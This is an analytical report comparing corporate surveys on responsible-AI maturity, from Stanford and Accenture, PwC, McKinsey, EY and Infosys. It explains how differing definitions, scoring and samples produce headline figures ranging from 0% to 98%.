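Surveys of responsible AI since 2024 have produced headline figures ranging from 0% to 98%, depending mostly on what the researchers counted. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), by Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, describes the survey closest in time to PwC's, a joint project of Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture. PwC has since run similar surveys in the US and Ireland, and has asked chief executives worldwide about AI risk. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers about 500 organizations, and EY (2026) asked senior AI executives about their oversight of autonomous systems.

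| Survey | Date | Sample | Who answered | What counts as mature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | February–March 2024 | 1,000 organizations in about 20 countries | Senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue | Top level for structures and policies; top level for risk measures in full use | 9%; 0.8% |
| PwC, US | April 2024 | 1,001 | Executives at organizations using or planning to use AI | "Fully implemented" | 11% |
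| PwC, US | September–October 2025 | 310 | Business leaders, director level and up | Two highest of four stages | 61% |
| McKinsey | December 2025–January 2026 | About 500 organizations | People responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment | Average level, out of 4 | 2.3 |
| PwC, worldwide | Published 2026 | Global | Chief executives | Formalized AI risk processes | 51% |
| PwC, Ireland | Published May 2026 | Probably 40 to 60 | Business leaders | Highest of four stages | 19% |
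| EY, US | Published September 2026 | 202 | Senior decision-makers at large public companies | A formal AI governance policy | 98% |

### Stanford and Accenture's two scores

Reuel and colleagues describe their eligibility rules in much more detail than PwC does. Respondents needed some insight into their company's responsible-AI decisions, and the company had to be using AI or planning to within two years. The researchers also excluded companies that saw no relevant AI risks and expected no AI regulation. An outside firm recruited respondents through LinkedIn and other channels and offered them incentives, so this sample wasn't random either.

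The researchers screened out people who finished unusually fast or gave the same answer throughout. PwC doesn't say whether it removed such people, who could have inflated its 11% figure.

Each company received two scores from 0 to 100. The first, organizational maturity, covers structures and policies such as leadership support, staff training and a process for identifying risks. Eight questions each offered five answers, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the score is the average. The top level starts at 87.5. A company could therefore reach it with the best answer on four questions and the second-best on the other four:

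(4 × 100 + 4 × 75) ÷ 8 = 87.5

The second-best answer was often demanding. On identifying risks, it described a structured approach that was already "fully operationalized", and the best answer added dedicated staff or other resources to anticipate new risks. An executive who chose the second-best answer could reasonably have told PwC that the practice was fully implemented. By this measure, 9% of the companies reached the top level and most were one level below.

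Operational maturity covers specific risk measures, such as correcting bias or defending a model against attack. Respondents chose the risks relevant to their company, then reported which measures for those risks were in full use. Each measure in full use scored 100 points, and a partly rolled-out measure scored zero. The average score was around 35, and 7% of companies scored zero. Only eight of the 1,000 companies (0.8%) reached the top level, which required full use of at least seven of every eight relevant measures.

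This scoring can give a lower score to a company that does more. Suppose an insurer considers only privacy relevant and has every privacy measure in full use, so it scores 100. A competitor that also considers fairness, security and reliability relevant, and has half of a much longer list of measures in full use, scores 50. Reuel and colleagues found that companies naming more risks tended to have lower operational scores. They suggest that more risk makes the work harder, but the scoring method could explain some of the pattern.

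No company reached the top level on both scores, which isn't very surprising because only eight reached it on the operational score. Even if the two scores were unrelated, there would be about a 47% chance (0.91⁸) that none of those eight were among the 9% with top organizational scores. The gap between that 9% and the 0.8% with top operational scores is better evidence that companies' policies were more developed than their practices, although the stricter scoring of the operational measure probably accounts for some of the gap.

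PwC's list mixed the two kinds of work, so its 11% and the 9% don't confirm each other, even though they are close.

### One set of answers, several headlines

Accenture's *From compliance to confidence* (2024) presents the same data differently. It also covers 1,000 executives in 19 industries, from a survey conducted with Stanford, and repeats the 9% and below-1% figures. But Accenture combined the organizational and operational scores with a third score, for generative AI, and sorted the companies into four new stages. It put 8% at the "principles" stage, 78% at "program", 14% at "practice" and none at the top stage, "pioneer".

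A journalist could accurately report from Accenture's survey that 92% of companies had at least a responsible-AI program, that 14% had put responsible AI into practice, or that no company was fully mature. Accenture also reports that 19% of the same companies had scaled more than half of the risk measures it asked about, and that 43% had not yet put their monitoring fully into operation, which means 57% had.

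Consulting firms also tend to grade companies against standards the firms wrote themselves. In spring 2025, EY surveyed 975 senior executives and reported that a third of companies had the protocols to meet every part of EY's responsible-AI framework. *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential*, from the IT services company Infosys, reports that 2% of companies met Infosys' own standard. The same company could meet one standard and fail the other. Both firms also sell help with AI.

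### PwC's later surveys

In the fall of 2025, PwC asked 310 US business leaders which of four stages their organization had reached. Of these, 28% chose the "strategic" stage and 33% the "embedded" stage, a total of 61%. Another 21% said their organization was still developing training and governance structures, and 18% said it was at an early stage.

The 11% and the 61% reported 18 months later can't be compared directly because the two questions measure different things. The 11% is the share of respondents who gave the top answer about specific capabilities. In 2025, respondents chose one description for their whole organization, and the 61% is the share who chose either of the top two.

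Neither of those two stages requires a finished program. PwC Ireland, which used the same stages, describes "embedded" as having practices and guidance that the organization has not yet fully adopted, which would not have counted as full implementation in 2024. It describes "strategic" as a recognized business priority with executive sponsorship, which a company could have before testing any models. A company could therefore belong to both the 61% in 2025 and the 89% that had not reported full implementation in 2024.

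The samples also differ. The 2025 survey included directors and had less than a third as many respondents as the 2024 survey. PwC says only that the 2025 respondents' companies covered a range of sizes, and does not mention the 2024 requirement that companies use or plan to use AI.

Other apparent trends between the two surveys are just as doubtful. In 2024, 41% of executives reported a measurable improvement in customer experience, and in 2025, 55% selected customer experience as a benefit. But the 2025 question asked what benefits organizations "can gain" from responsible AI, so respondents could select it even if their own companies had gained nothing. The leading obstacle in 2024, difficulty quantifying risk mitigation, does not appear among the 2025 answers. The 2025 survey used a new list, and the top answer, chosen by about half of respondents, was difficulty turning principles into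 working processes. The earlier obstacle's absence doesn't necessarily mean that companies had learned to quantify the losses they avoided.

In PwC Ireland's survey, published in May 2026, 77% of organizations were past the initial stage, close to the 82% in the US. But between 45% and 52% of US respondents called their company "very effective" at each of eight practices, compared with between 14% and 33% of Irish respondents. For employee training, the figures were 49% in the US and 14% in Ireland. American companies may be better at these practices, or Irish respondents may be more reluctant to choose the top answer. Reuel and colleagues warn that cultural differences can affect this kind of survey.

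The Irish sample was also probably very small. The text of PwC Ireland's article gives no sample size, but it contains 26 different Irish percentages, and a sample of 57 people could produce all of them. A sample of 43 could produce all but one. Since 57 people can produce only 58 of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, it would be a remarkable coincidence if 26 different percentages from a large survey all fell among those 58. With so few respondents, the gap between the 19% of Irish organizations at the strategic stage and the 28% in the US could easily be chance, but the gap on training is too big for that.

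In PwC's 2026 global survey of chief executives, 51% reported formalized AI risk processes. This is also a lower standard than full implementation, because a company can formalize a process by writing it down and approving it.

### McKinsey on spending and ownership

McKinsey scores organizations on a four-level scale, and its average rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3 in 2026. These scores are a better basis for a trend than PwC's surveys because McKinsey used a similar scoring model both times, although it added a fifth dimension in 2026. The new dimension covers controls on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. Only about 30% of organizations reached level three or higher on it. If it lowered the 2026 average, scores on the original four dimensions rose slightly more than the overall average did. The respondents may also have differed between the two years.

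In McKinsey's survey, organizations that invested at least $25 million in responsible AI had significantly higher maturity scores and were far more likely to report that AI had added more than 5% to their operating profit. McKinsey concludes that such investment is "a key enabler of sustained value creation". But $25 million is 5% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, so most organizations spending that much must be very large and could probably afford better AI anyway.

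Organizations with a clear owner for responsible AI, such as a dedicated AI governance role, also scored higher in McKinsey's survey, averaging 2.6 compared with 1.8 for those with nobody clearly accountable. That fits PwC's advice to put one executive in charge. However, governance is one of the five dimensions McKinsey scores, so assigning an owner may raise the score directly, even if it improves nothing else.

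### EY and the oversight of AI agents

EY's September 2026 survey comes closest to showing what happens to policies after companies adopt them. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) summarizes responses from 202 decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Ninety-eight percent had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said they could not detect unauthorized AI agents in their systems. Of the 91% testing or deploying agents, roughly half had not updated their governance to deal with them.

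In *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, Gonzalez (2026) reports that 47% of the decision-makers knew their organization had bypassed governance to deploy AI faster. If both percentages cover the full sample, at least 45% worked at companies that had a policy and bypassed it. People have little reason to falsely admit this, so the 47% figure is probably more reliable than the 98%, and may be too low.

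Neely also reports that 92% of organizations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems. EY sells assurance, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but the result is plausible because a careful reviewer can usually find a problem.

Later in the year, EY and the research firm Oxford Economics ran a larger survey of 1,754 business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery capabilities across most or all of their agents. But 41% let agents make or approve important business decisions, so at least 35% did so without that coverage. EY (2026) emphasizes that organizations with these controls were more likely to report greater savings, but this finding is open to the same objection as McKinsey's result on spending.

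Surveys differ widely on how many organizations have had AI incidents. About 8% of organizations in McKinsey's survey reported incidents, while 36% in EY's September survey had suffered one with material negative effects, and Infosys found that 95% had experienced incidents over two years. Infosys counted regulatory noncompliance and privacy violations as well as security breaches. Different definitions and samples probably explain most of this range, since the true rate is unlikely to vary twelvefold among broadly similar companies.

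### Studies of the people who do the work

All of these surveys involve a firm that sells AI services, and most rely on senior people's accounts of their own organizations. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) instead reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, of people in industry who work on AI, including engineers, data scientists and designers. Most of the studies used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so the review has commercial ties too, but academics took part in 87% of the studies.

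The review supports the view that companies have made real progress. In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness, and those who had tested one often did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Studies since 2023 more often describe established testing procedures and specialized jobs. Some companies now include good documentation in employees' performance targets. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and the practitioners saw a broad shift toward taking AI ethics seriously.

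Deng and colleagues also found that awareness had grown faster than expertise, and that practitioners often lacked the training and organizational support to do the work well. Similarly, nearly 60% of McKinsey's respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier. Executives may lack expertise too. When EY asked senior executives in 2025 to identify the right controls for five AI risks, only 12% answered correctly on average, and chief risk officers did no better, at 11%. EY decided which answers were right, but the result raises doubts about how well executives can judge whether their company's controls are complete.

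The review can't provide a percentage to compare with PwC's 11%, because its studies are mostly small, only nine included participants from Asia, and few researchers watched people at work instead of asking them about it. But it describes how a company can officially adopt a practice without carrying it out. In the few studies of regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, organizations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned it to people with the expertise to do it.
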